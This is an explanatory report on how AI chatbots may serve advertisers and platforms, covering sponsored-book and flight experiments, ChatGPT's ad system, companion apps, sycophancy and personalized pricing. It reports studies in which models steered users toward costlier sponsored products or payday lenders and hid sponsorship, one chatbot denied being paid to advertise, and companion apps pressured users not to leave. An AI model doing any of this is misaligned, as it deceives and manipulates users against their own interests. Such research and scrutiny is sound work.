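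Each person used one of five versions of the shop. One was a search page with sponsored books at the top. In the other four, people talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, three American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3). In the placement version, the chatbot showed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the three steering versions, it had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these added a "Sponsored" label and warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books. In another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

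| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with steering | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with labeled steering | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed steering | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

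Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot did no more than place those books first. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised that share to 61.2 percent, almost three times the rate in search. The five models were about equally effective.

Placement in a chatbot may still have some effect. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could have missed a smaller one, and the estimated difference between chat placement and search was 4.4 points. If that difference is real, chat placement brought sponsored books about a fifth more buyers than search did, an increase advertisers would pay for.

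What companies say they sell is much closer to placement than to steering. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI and the search company Perplexity as examples of adding an ad without changing the answer. The match with the bookshop's placement version is loose, because ChatGPT labels its ads and matches them to the user, while the bookshop's sponsored books had no label and were picked for sponsorship at random. But the 61.2 percent figure clearly doesn't describe the kind of advertising OpenAI says it offers.

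### How the steering worked, and who noticed

The steering chatbots praised sponsored books extravagantly in nearly every conversation. They also described a sponsored book in about 67 more words than the others, and seldom made plainly false claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. This link may not be causal, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each person.

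The researchers measured detection by asking people whether they had noticed bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. Under open steering, 22.3 percent of people noticed bias, compared with 14.6 percent under concealed steering. The published scores imply that roughly one person in ten also reported bias in the two placement versions, so concealed steering added little suspicion.

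The label and warning doubled the detection score but did not significantly reduce the effect of steering. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label without realizing that the chatbot's arguments were advertising too. Some may also have understood this and not minded, since a sponsored novel can still be good. Labeled steering can still be manipulation, however, because the label disclosed which books had sponsors but not that the chatbot was talking down the rest.

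After choosing, people could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers conclude that the steering created genuine conviction. A more cautious reading is that people valued the books they were steered toward no less than people in the other versions valued theirs. Most people didn't value their book much, since they preferred the dollar even though books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. A choice that people care so little about may be unusually easy to change, so the result may not apply to laptops or mortgages.

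The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three steering versions, equivalent to about one in seven of those who had kept it the first time.

### When a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's

Salvi and colleagues explicitly told their models to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond to a milder request. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The site's instructions suggested favoring those airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

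Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. In a further test that varied the commission and the user's wealth, most models responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission, so they were not simply maximizing the site's income.

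The researchers also had users ask to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they didn't mention the sponsorship in 65 percent of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers from any model.

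The worst results came from a test about payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote certain lenders if the user's benefit required it. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever did. Payday loans resemble the products that platforms push in Acemoglu and colleagues' glossiness model, because they bring immediate relief and their costs come later.

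These tests included no human buyers, so they measure what models recommend, not what people would then do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 percent of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0 percent. When the researchers added a short request from the user to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0 percent and zero, respectively.

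The table probably had less effect than the title suggests, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, reduced the rates to 2.4 and 6.5 percent. A user with a clear criterion can apparently override a sponsor quite easily, but this is less helpful to someone choosing a novel or a therapist, and the user must first suspect a problem. With GPT-4o, the site owner's instruction to serve only the customer reduced the rate from 45 to 26 percent, while the user's request for a table reduced it to zero.

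In the loan test, the open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues did not test whether a protective request would prevent this. They argue that a person in financial distress cannot compare offers, and that only safety training by the model's developer can prevent such recommendations.

The exact rates in their study are not reliable because they depend on which separate AI model was used to identify the flight each reply recommended. On the same replies from the open-weight models, GPT-4o counted 47 percent as recommending the sponsored flight, while two other models counted 65 and 71 percent. The request for a table nearly eliminated the problem regardless of which of the three models did the counting.

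### How people see ads inside answers

Even if ads inside answers sell well, they could be a poor business because users dislike them. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues gave each of 179 people one of three versions of a chatbot. One had no ads, one worked products into its answers without a label, and one did the same but added a "Sponsored" link below the answer. The system inferred each person's interests and personality from the conversation and used them to personalize the ads. The participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality.

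About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it. In the versions that ran on GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Opinions became more negative once the researchers brought up advertising, and many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive. About 18 people questioned the chatbot about the ads, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

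Each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, and the study measured opinions, not purchases. The results still suggest that disliking ads protects users only if they recognize the ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 65 percent called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. A company that relied on unlabeled ads would therefore depend on most of its users not finding out about them.

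Xu and colleagues propose a design in which the chatbot first writes its answer without any ads, and a separate system then inserts labeled ads that the company has already checked. This prevents advertisers from steering the answer, but the company still has to choose between pleasing its users and giving advertisers the attention they pay for. Ai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 human judgments on where to put an ad in an otherwise identical answer. The positions that made an ad easiest to notice tended to be the ones people liked least. When the ads had labels, people's preference shifted toward the end of the answer.

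### Political persuasion and how long it lasts

The shopping experiments each lasted a single session, while research on political persuasion has followed people for longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about a nonpolitical subject, the AI raised agreement by about 13.9 points and elite competitive debaters raised it by 8.3, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance.

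The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

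Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, researchers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

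This fading matters less for selling than for politics, because a shop needs the effect to last only until the customer pays, while a political campaign needs it to last until the election. The charity kept the donations even though the effect later disappeared.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI made people more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Despite its low stakes, the bookshop experiment is therefore better evidence about selling than the much larger body of research on political opinions.

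All these studies paid people to take part. The political conversations in the study of debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is far more attention than most advertisers can expect. Shopping chatbots have an advantage because their users come to them for advice.

### Whether steering would pay

Researchers gave the instructions in all of these experiments, so the results can't show whether companies give similar ones. They do show that a company could do so cheaply. The bookshop's placement and steering versions used the same models and the same screen, and differed only in the chatbot's instructions. Many of the models on the flight-booking site needed only a suggestion. A company that sells placement would need little extra engineering to sell steering.

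The profit from steering is less certain. Steering changed which book people chose but did not make them more likely to keep a book rather than a dollar. In a real shop, a sponsor might therefore take most of its extra sales from rivals. The chatbot's owner could still profit, because those rivals would have a reason to pay for steering too.

The owner would also risk losing users. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a $7.40 book, and the owner earns a 10 percent commission on sponsored sales, a rate invented for this example. Going by the bookshop results, concealed steering would produce 183 more sponsored sales than search, worth about $135. OpenAI's forecast implies that it will earn $36 per user from advertising in 2030, so the gain equals a year's advertising revenue from about four users. The detection score suggests that roughly 95 of the 1,000 could tell which books the chatbot was pushing,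 and if four of them left for a year, the lost revenue would cancel the gain. But if all 1,000 bought a book every month, the owner would earn about $1,600 a year from steering, and about 45 users would have to leave to cancel that.

Whether steering is profitable therefore depends on how often people shop, how many of them eventually notice and how easily they can switch to another chatbot. A single-session experiment can't measure any of these. Repeated use might make people more suspicious, or it might build trust that makes steering more effective. The researchers also assigned sponsorship at random, whereas sponsors would choose whom to target, so a commercial system might be more persuasive than the one in the experiment.

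## Observations of consumer products: advertising, time spent and personal prices

Finding out whether companies actually make their chatbots steer buyers requires examining the products on sale. Researchers and reporters have studied advertising inside AI products, designs that keep people talking, and prices that vary between shoppers. Much of the evidence on advertising comes from the companies themselves, so it is more reliable about their promises than their conduct.

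### How ChatGPT came to carry ads

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" for the company and described the mix of ads and AI as "uniquely unsettling", according to The Hacker News (2026). A year later OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run its applications. She had spent a decade at Meta and four years in charge of the grocery delivery company Instacart, according to Digiday. In December 2025 Altman postponed advertising again so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, PPC Land (2026) reports.

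The postponement lasted six weeks. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) connects the reversal to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss. Altman's own explanation was that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. On either account, OpenAI turned to advertising because it needed money, despite Altman's dislike of it, as the selection claim would predict.

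OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026, described the first planned ads as "based on your current conversation". It also mentioned personalization and promised a way to turn it off. When the ads appeared on 9 February, OpenAI was using past chats and past reactions to ads as well as the current conversation.

ChatGPT's advertising expanded quickly. In May OpenAI let American businesses buy ads without going through its sales staff and dropped a $50,000 minimum, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced in August that ads would reach 31 more countries, and by late October the total was 89.

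OpenAI dropped some of its early limits on ads. In February, its help pages listed the moment after generating an image among the times when ads would not appear, TechInformed noted. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is making an image. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes this as bringing advertising into the time people spend waiting. OpenAI broke no promise by dropping the February rule, which described a test and was not one of the five principles.

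### How ChatGPT selects an ad

*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's October explanation of how it selects ads for ChatGPT. Suppose someone asks for a dinner for twelve that can be cooked a day ahead. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find possible ads. A language model trained for the job then interprets the conversation and nominates candidates, perhaps a grocery delivery firm and a maker of casserole dishes. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that this model works out what the person wants from several turns of the conversation.

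Next, the system checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to draw a response. It removes ads that break OpenAI's policies, fall outside the advertiser's chosen audience or budget, or duplicate another ad. An auction decides the winning ad and what the advertiser pays. A final check can still drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

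OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but the usual method multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance. If the grocery firm bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and the dish maker bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, they score 2.4 and 2.0. The grocery firm wins and pays $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the dish maker's score. The dish maker could still have won by bidding more than $6.

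Weighting ads by relevance partly protects users from the advertisers with the most money, but a relevant ad can still be for a bad product. Advertisers can now ask the system to find people likely to buy, and it learns from purchases but not from whether buyers were still satisfied a year later. Glossy products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model benefit from this gap between buying and lasting satisfaction.

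ChatGPT's ad system always uses the current conversation, the text of the ad, the page it links to, and "context hints" in which the advertiser describes suitable conversations. If personalization is on, it also uses the user's wider history with ChatGPT. During 2026 OpenAI added targeting by place and "custom audiences", which on other platforms are usually lists of people the advertiser already knows. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that sends OpenAI data on what people do after they click.

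### Whether OpenAI has kept its promises

| Promise of January 2026 | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advertising supports wider access to AI | Too vague to test, though the free version remains |
| Ads don't influence answers | OpenAI describes separate systems, which outsiders can't inspect |
| Conversations stay private from advertisers | Advertisers receive totals, but a click can reveal a topic |
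| Users control their data and can avoid ads | Kept, through settings and paid plans |
| ChatGPT doesn't optimize for time spent, and trust comes before revenue | OpenAI reports steady trust but gives no figures |

OpenAI has not clearly broken any of the five promises. The second one matters most, and the separation of the two systems is a good reason to believe it. But a company with separate systems could still train its main model to steer more conversations toward shopping, which would influence answers even if no individual ad did. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this. An outsider could check for it by asking the same questions over many months and recording how often the answers suggest buying something.

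Ads in ChatGPT can reveal a little about a user's conversation to the advertiser, much as search ads can reveal what a user searched for. For example, a recruitment firm could write a context hint for people who are thinking of leaving their jobs, and put a distinctive code in that ad's link, which OpenAI permits. When someone follows the link and fills in a form, the firm can guess what that person was discussing with ChatGPT, though it can't be sure because hints don't guarantee a match.

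OpenAI also promised to keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health. In October it publicized results from WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Both could have advertised next to recipes, so this doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but the promise depends heavily on what OpenAI counts as health. The system also sometimes misjudges topics. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads were appearing in unrelated conversations and that results after users clicked were disappointing.

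The biggest change came in September, when OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an ad, a person can chat with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had described such an agent as answering questions, recommending products and collecting potential customers' details. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that the chat is clearly labeled and stays separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. She adds that OpenAI will also adapt the wording of ads to the conversation.

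If a sponsored agent argues for its sponsor's products, it is actively steering users, though openly. This doesn't break OpenAI's promise about answers, because OpenAI doesn't count the agent's replies as ChatGPT's answers. Someone who chooses to talk to a shop's agent may be no more deceived than someone who walks into the shop. But the conversation takes place inside an app that people are used to trusting for impartial advice, and in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, a label did little to weaken the steering. OpenAI has published nothing on whether users keep in mind the difference between the agent's replies and ChatGPT's answers.

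### What Meta, Google and Anthropic chose

In October 2025, Meta announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Its example was a person who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health or several other sensitive subjects to select ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their ad preferences but could not completely opt out of having their AI chats used this way.

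This is surveillance as defined here, and it is harder to notice than an ad under an answer. A ChatGPT user can guess why a meal kit ad appears below a recipe, but a Facebook user can't when the ad appears two days after asking for a recipe. Meta presented the change as a way to make recommendations more relevant. Nobody outside the company has measured whether it harms anyone.

Google places labeled ads in and around the AI-written summaries in its search engine, and tells advertisers that it matches the ads to both the search and the content of the summary. The summary thus helps select the ad, whereas steering would mean that the ad shaped the summary. PPC Land reports that Google extended these ads to 11 countries in December 2025. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a month later Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, its separate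 chatbot. Altman had said in November that Google's ads were "dependent on Google doing badly". Brin and Page made roughly the same argument in 1998, and it now applies to ChatGPT as well.

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why the company refuses ads. In one of its examples, a user mentions trouble sleeping, and an assistant that sells ads has a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something, instead of only exploring the causes. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximize the time people spend in the product. It left open the possibility of changing its policy and promised to explain why if it did.

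Meta's and Google's choices, like Anthropic's refusal, fit the selection claim only in hindsight. Meta depends on advertising, and Google can earn money from search without putting ads in Gemini.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A company can also profit by making people stay longer. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, and many earn money from subscriptions, ads or in-app purchases. The researchers had a language model pose as a user, chat with each of six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app.

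Five of the apps answered goodbyes with emotional pressure, in 37 percent of cases on average. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others offered something interesting, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to improve well-being, never did any of this, so companions built from language models don't have to behave this way.

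In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people seldom write much after an ordinary goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some wrote back only to insist that they were leaving. Needy or controlling replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

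This is close to a pure case of manipulation, since it exploits politeness and curiosity for the benefit of the app's owner. It is unclear whether the owners intended it, because a model could learn clinging behavior from romantic fiction or from training that rewards long conversations. Replika told *Wired* that its app lets users log off easily and encourages breaks. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study. The researchers measured extra messages and annoyance in single sessions. They did not measure harm to lonely or very young people who use these apps every day, though such harm is a reasonable inference.

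### Flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that excessively praised users' ideas and endorsed their feelings. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other rewards that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the ratings and the trials with users looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

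Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in those trials had been more likely to come back every day to the version OpenAI chose. They also described an October memo in which the head of ChatGPT set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Three months later OpenAI promised that it does not optimize for time spent. That promise can be consistent with the goal, because a person can visit daily without staying long, but a casual reader might think it also covers how often people visit.

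The trials suggest that people prefer flattery, and controlled experiments support this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. In further experiments, 1,604 people read or received advice about conflicts with others. In one of these, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got flattering advice became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

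Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and considered it unbiased. When the researchers separated the chatbot's one-sided facts from its emotional validation, the facts accounted for the change in opinions and the validation for the enjoyment. So a company could in principle make a chatbot enjoyable without making it one-sided.

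These effects were measured, but only on opinions and stated intentions right after a conversation. No one followed the participants to see whether they apologized. The evidence of severe harm consists of individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including three who died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

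The April episode is also not a clear case of manipulation for profit. OpenAI's engineers seem to have been trying to give people what they liked, and the model became flattering because they measured that badly. Public ridicule made the company reverse course within days, and it lost little by doing so. A model that flattered users more mildly might have escaped notice, and Cheng's results suggest that users would have trusted it more.

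### Different prices for different people

Personal data can also help a seller estimate how much each customer is willing to pay. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings on what it calls surveillance pricing. The FTC had ordered information from eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice, and the findings draw on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. These companies had worked with at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing shops. Their tools could use a person's location, demographic details, past purchases and mouse movements on a page.

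The staff illustrated this with invented cases that named no seller. In one, a shop infers that a customer is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the results. The FTC did not report how often sellers charged people different prices for the same item, or how much anyone lost. Two of the five commissioners objected to publishing findings from an unfinished study.

The most widely reported test of actual prices involved Instacart, Simo's former company. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, published a test in which 437 volunteers checked the same groceries from the same stores at the same time. Nearly three quarters of the items had more than one price. At a Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the volunteer. The totals for identical baskets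 differed by about 7 percent on average.

The volunteers could observe that the prices differed but not why, although many people took the differences as proof of pricing by personal profile. Instacart replied that a small number of retailers were running randomized tests through Eversight, a pricing company it had bought in 2022, and that the tests used no personal data. In such a test, a computer assigns each shopper a price at random, and the retailer learns how sales respond to the price. Pricing by profile would mean charging a particular shopper more because their data suggest they will pay it. The volunteers' results fit Instacart's explanation but can't confirm it.

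The groups estimated that the price differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year. That is probably too high for most people, since a household would lose that much only if it got the higher prices on every trip. Some shoppers paid less than they would have without the tests. Instacart ended the tests two weeks after the findings appeared, conceding that they had fallen short for some customers. Random tests can also help a retailer set personal prices later, because it can use records of who bought at which price to estimate how much each kind of shopper will pay.

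Delta Air Lines caused similar confusion in July 2025, when its president told investors that AI was helping to set 3 percent of its domestic fares and that he hoped to reach 20 percent by the end of the year. Senators asked whether the airline was using personal profiles to set fares. Delta answered that it did not use personal data to set individual fares and had no plans to. An airline can change fares hourly in response to demand while offering everyone the same fare at any given moment.

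Clear cases of personal pricing do exist. When the dating app Tinder launched its paid version in 2015, it charged $19.99 a month to Americans over 30 and $9.99 to younger ones. Tinder needed only users' dates of birth to do this, not advanced technology. It defended the lower price as a discount for people with less money.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra measured what a richer customer profile is worth. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. ZipRecruiter first quoted random prices to new customers, and the economists used the responses to predict what each kind of employer would pay. They then tested personal prices on other customers. Customers as a group were worse off than under the most profitable single price, but more than 60 percent of them would pay less, because the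 high prices went to a minority.

ZipRecruiter's expected profit from personal prices was 86 percent higher than from its old price of $99 a month, but most of the gain came from discovering that $99 was too low. Charging everyone the same, higher price would have raised profit by 55 percent, and using personal data raised it another 19 percent from that level. This is one of the few direct measurements of how profitable personal data can be, and it seems to support the content claim less strongly than the 86 percent figure alone would.

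## Usage and revenue data: what AI is used and paid for

The ZipRecruiter test put a value on personal data at one company. Judging the content claim for AI as a whole requires figures on total usage and revenue for each type of use. Usage and revenue can differ widely because most chatbot users pay nothing.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

The largest study of actual use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, all from adults on the free and paid consumer plans who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages. Software removed personal details, then a language model sorted the messages by topic and by whether they seemed to be for work.

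By the middle of 2025, practical guidance made up about 29 percent of ChatGPT use, while information seeking and writing each made up about 24 percent. Practical guidance includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas suited to the user's situation, and information seeking covers what people might otherwise look up with a search engine. In about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on text they supplied. Over the whole period, programming accounted for about 4 percent of messages and questions about products to buy for about 2 percent. Advertisers can reach more people than the 2 percent figure suggests, since a maker of casserole dishes can also advertise under a question about cooking.

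The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Work messages still grew from about 213 million a day to 716 million, but other messages grew from 238 million to 1.9 billion.

In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages were about health care, a larger share than programming had in the earlier study. OpenAI has promised to keep ads away from the topic.

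### Claude and the business surveys

Work makes up a larger share of Claude's use. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026 classed 46 percent of a million conversations from the previous November as work, 35 percent as personal and 19 percent as coursework. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up about a third of conversations in the Claude app and nearly half of the traffic from companies that connect their own software to the model. A follow-up in March found that personal use had risen to 42 percent, with most of the offsetting decline in coursework.

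A US Census Bureau survey found that about 18 percent of American businesses were using AI in early 2026, up from about 10 percent the previous autumn. Much of that increase came from a change in the survey question, which used to cover only the use of AI to produce goods or services and now covers any business function, including bookkeeping and hiring. In the European Union, a Eurostat survey found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024.

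The surveys offer some support for the content claim, because marketing is among the most common purposes for which firms report using AI. It ranked first in Eurostat's 2024 survey, at about a third of the firms that used AI, and marketing automation was also first on an earlier Census Bureau list. But marketing includes both writing product descriptions and profiling customers, and the surveys don't separate them. Like the count of countries that use AI surveillance, they also don't measure how heavily each user relies on AI.

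### Uses that these figures miss

Chatterji and colleagues left out users on ChatGPT's business plans and companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products, though much of the industry's revenue comes from those customers. They also left out government systems, so their data includes government use only when an official uses an ordinary account.

A larger gap is that usage studies miss people who are affected by AI but don't use it. These studies count requests, so they can't detect a face recognition camera identifying someone who walks past, or software rejecting a job applicant.

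Sorting conversations by topic also hides what people use the answers for. If a police officer pasted in a week of posts by local activists and asked for a summary, the classifier would record a writing task, just as it would if a fraudster asked the chatbot to make an email warmer. The studies are good evidence that most chatbot users want help with their own affairs, but weak evidence about how much surveillance AI performs.

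### Where OpenAI and Anthropic get their money

OpenAI names four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, usage fees from developers, and advertising. It doesn't publish the amount from each, but a rough estimate for subscriptions is $24 billion a year, about half the total, if each of ChatGPT's 100 million or so subscribers paid the standard $20 a month. The true figure could be higher or lower because OpenAI also sells $8 and $200 plans.

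OpenAI's advertising revenue reached a pace of $1 billion a year on 31 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI expected to exceed $40 billion in total annualized revenue. If it had already reached that level, advertising's share was at most 2.5 percent. OpenAI's total was about $50 billion in late November, and advertising's share rose to 4 percent before the holidays and 6 percent after Cyber Monday.

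Those totals are partly projections. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI adds its income from current subscriptions to an estimate of how much customers will use its products over a year. Customers who pay by usage can cut back at any time.

Anthropic's accounts are more reliable because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 2 November. Citing the filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Over the previous twelve months, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. More than 1,900 of them brought in over $1 million,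 and about 250 brought in over $10 million.

Only organizations spend that much, but the customer counts don't establish that organizations supply most of the revenue. If each of these customers had spent only the minimum for its group, together they would have paid about $5 billion over the twelve months, while Anthropic took in $33 billion in the last nine months alone. The familiar estimate that businesses supply about 80 percent of revenue also appears in a June report by the financial data company PitchBook (2026), in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview with PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, and in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. All three predate the November filing and may draw on the company's own statements, so their agreement adds little support for the estimate.

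The best available figure for a single product is for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rolfes says that its revenue passed a pace of $2.5 billion a year in February, or about 18 percent of the $14 billion total that Anthropic gave at the time. That was two and a half times the pace of all ChatGPT advertising revenue in August. Programming's full share of Anthropic's revenue is larger, because many companies use Claude through other firms' coding tools.

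The number of users is a poor guide to revenue. MediaPost cites EMARKETER forecasts that 5.4 percent of American internet users will use Claude in 2026 and 36.6 percent will use ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, more than OpenAI's $50 billion. Part of that gap comes from accounting. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps some of the money, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

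The label "business customer" doesn't show what the customer uses AI for, though. An advertising agency that has Claude write a thousand versions of an ad and an employer that has it read staff emails are both business customers. Anthropic's September 2025 usage report provides some evidence about these uses. Making marketing materials accounted for about 5 percent of the traffic from companies' own software, and programming accounted for far more.

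### Google and Meta

When Google and Meta are included, advertising becomes the largest source of revenue. In 2025, Google took in about $295 billion from advertising and Meta about $196 billion, which was 98 percent of Meta's revenue. The total, $491 billion, is roughly four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their current annual pace.

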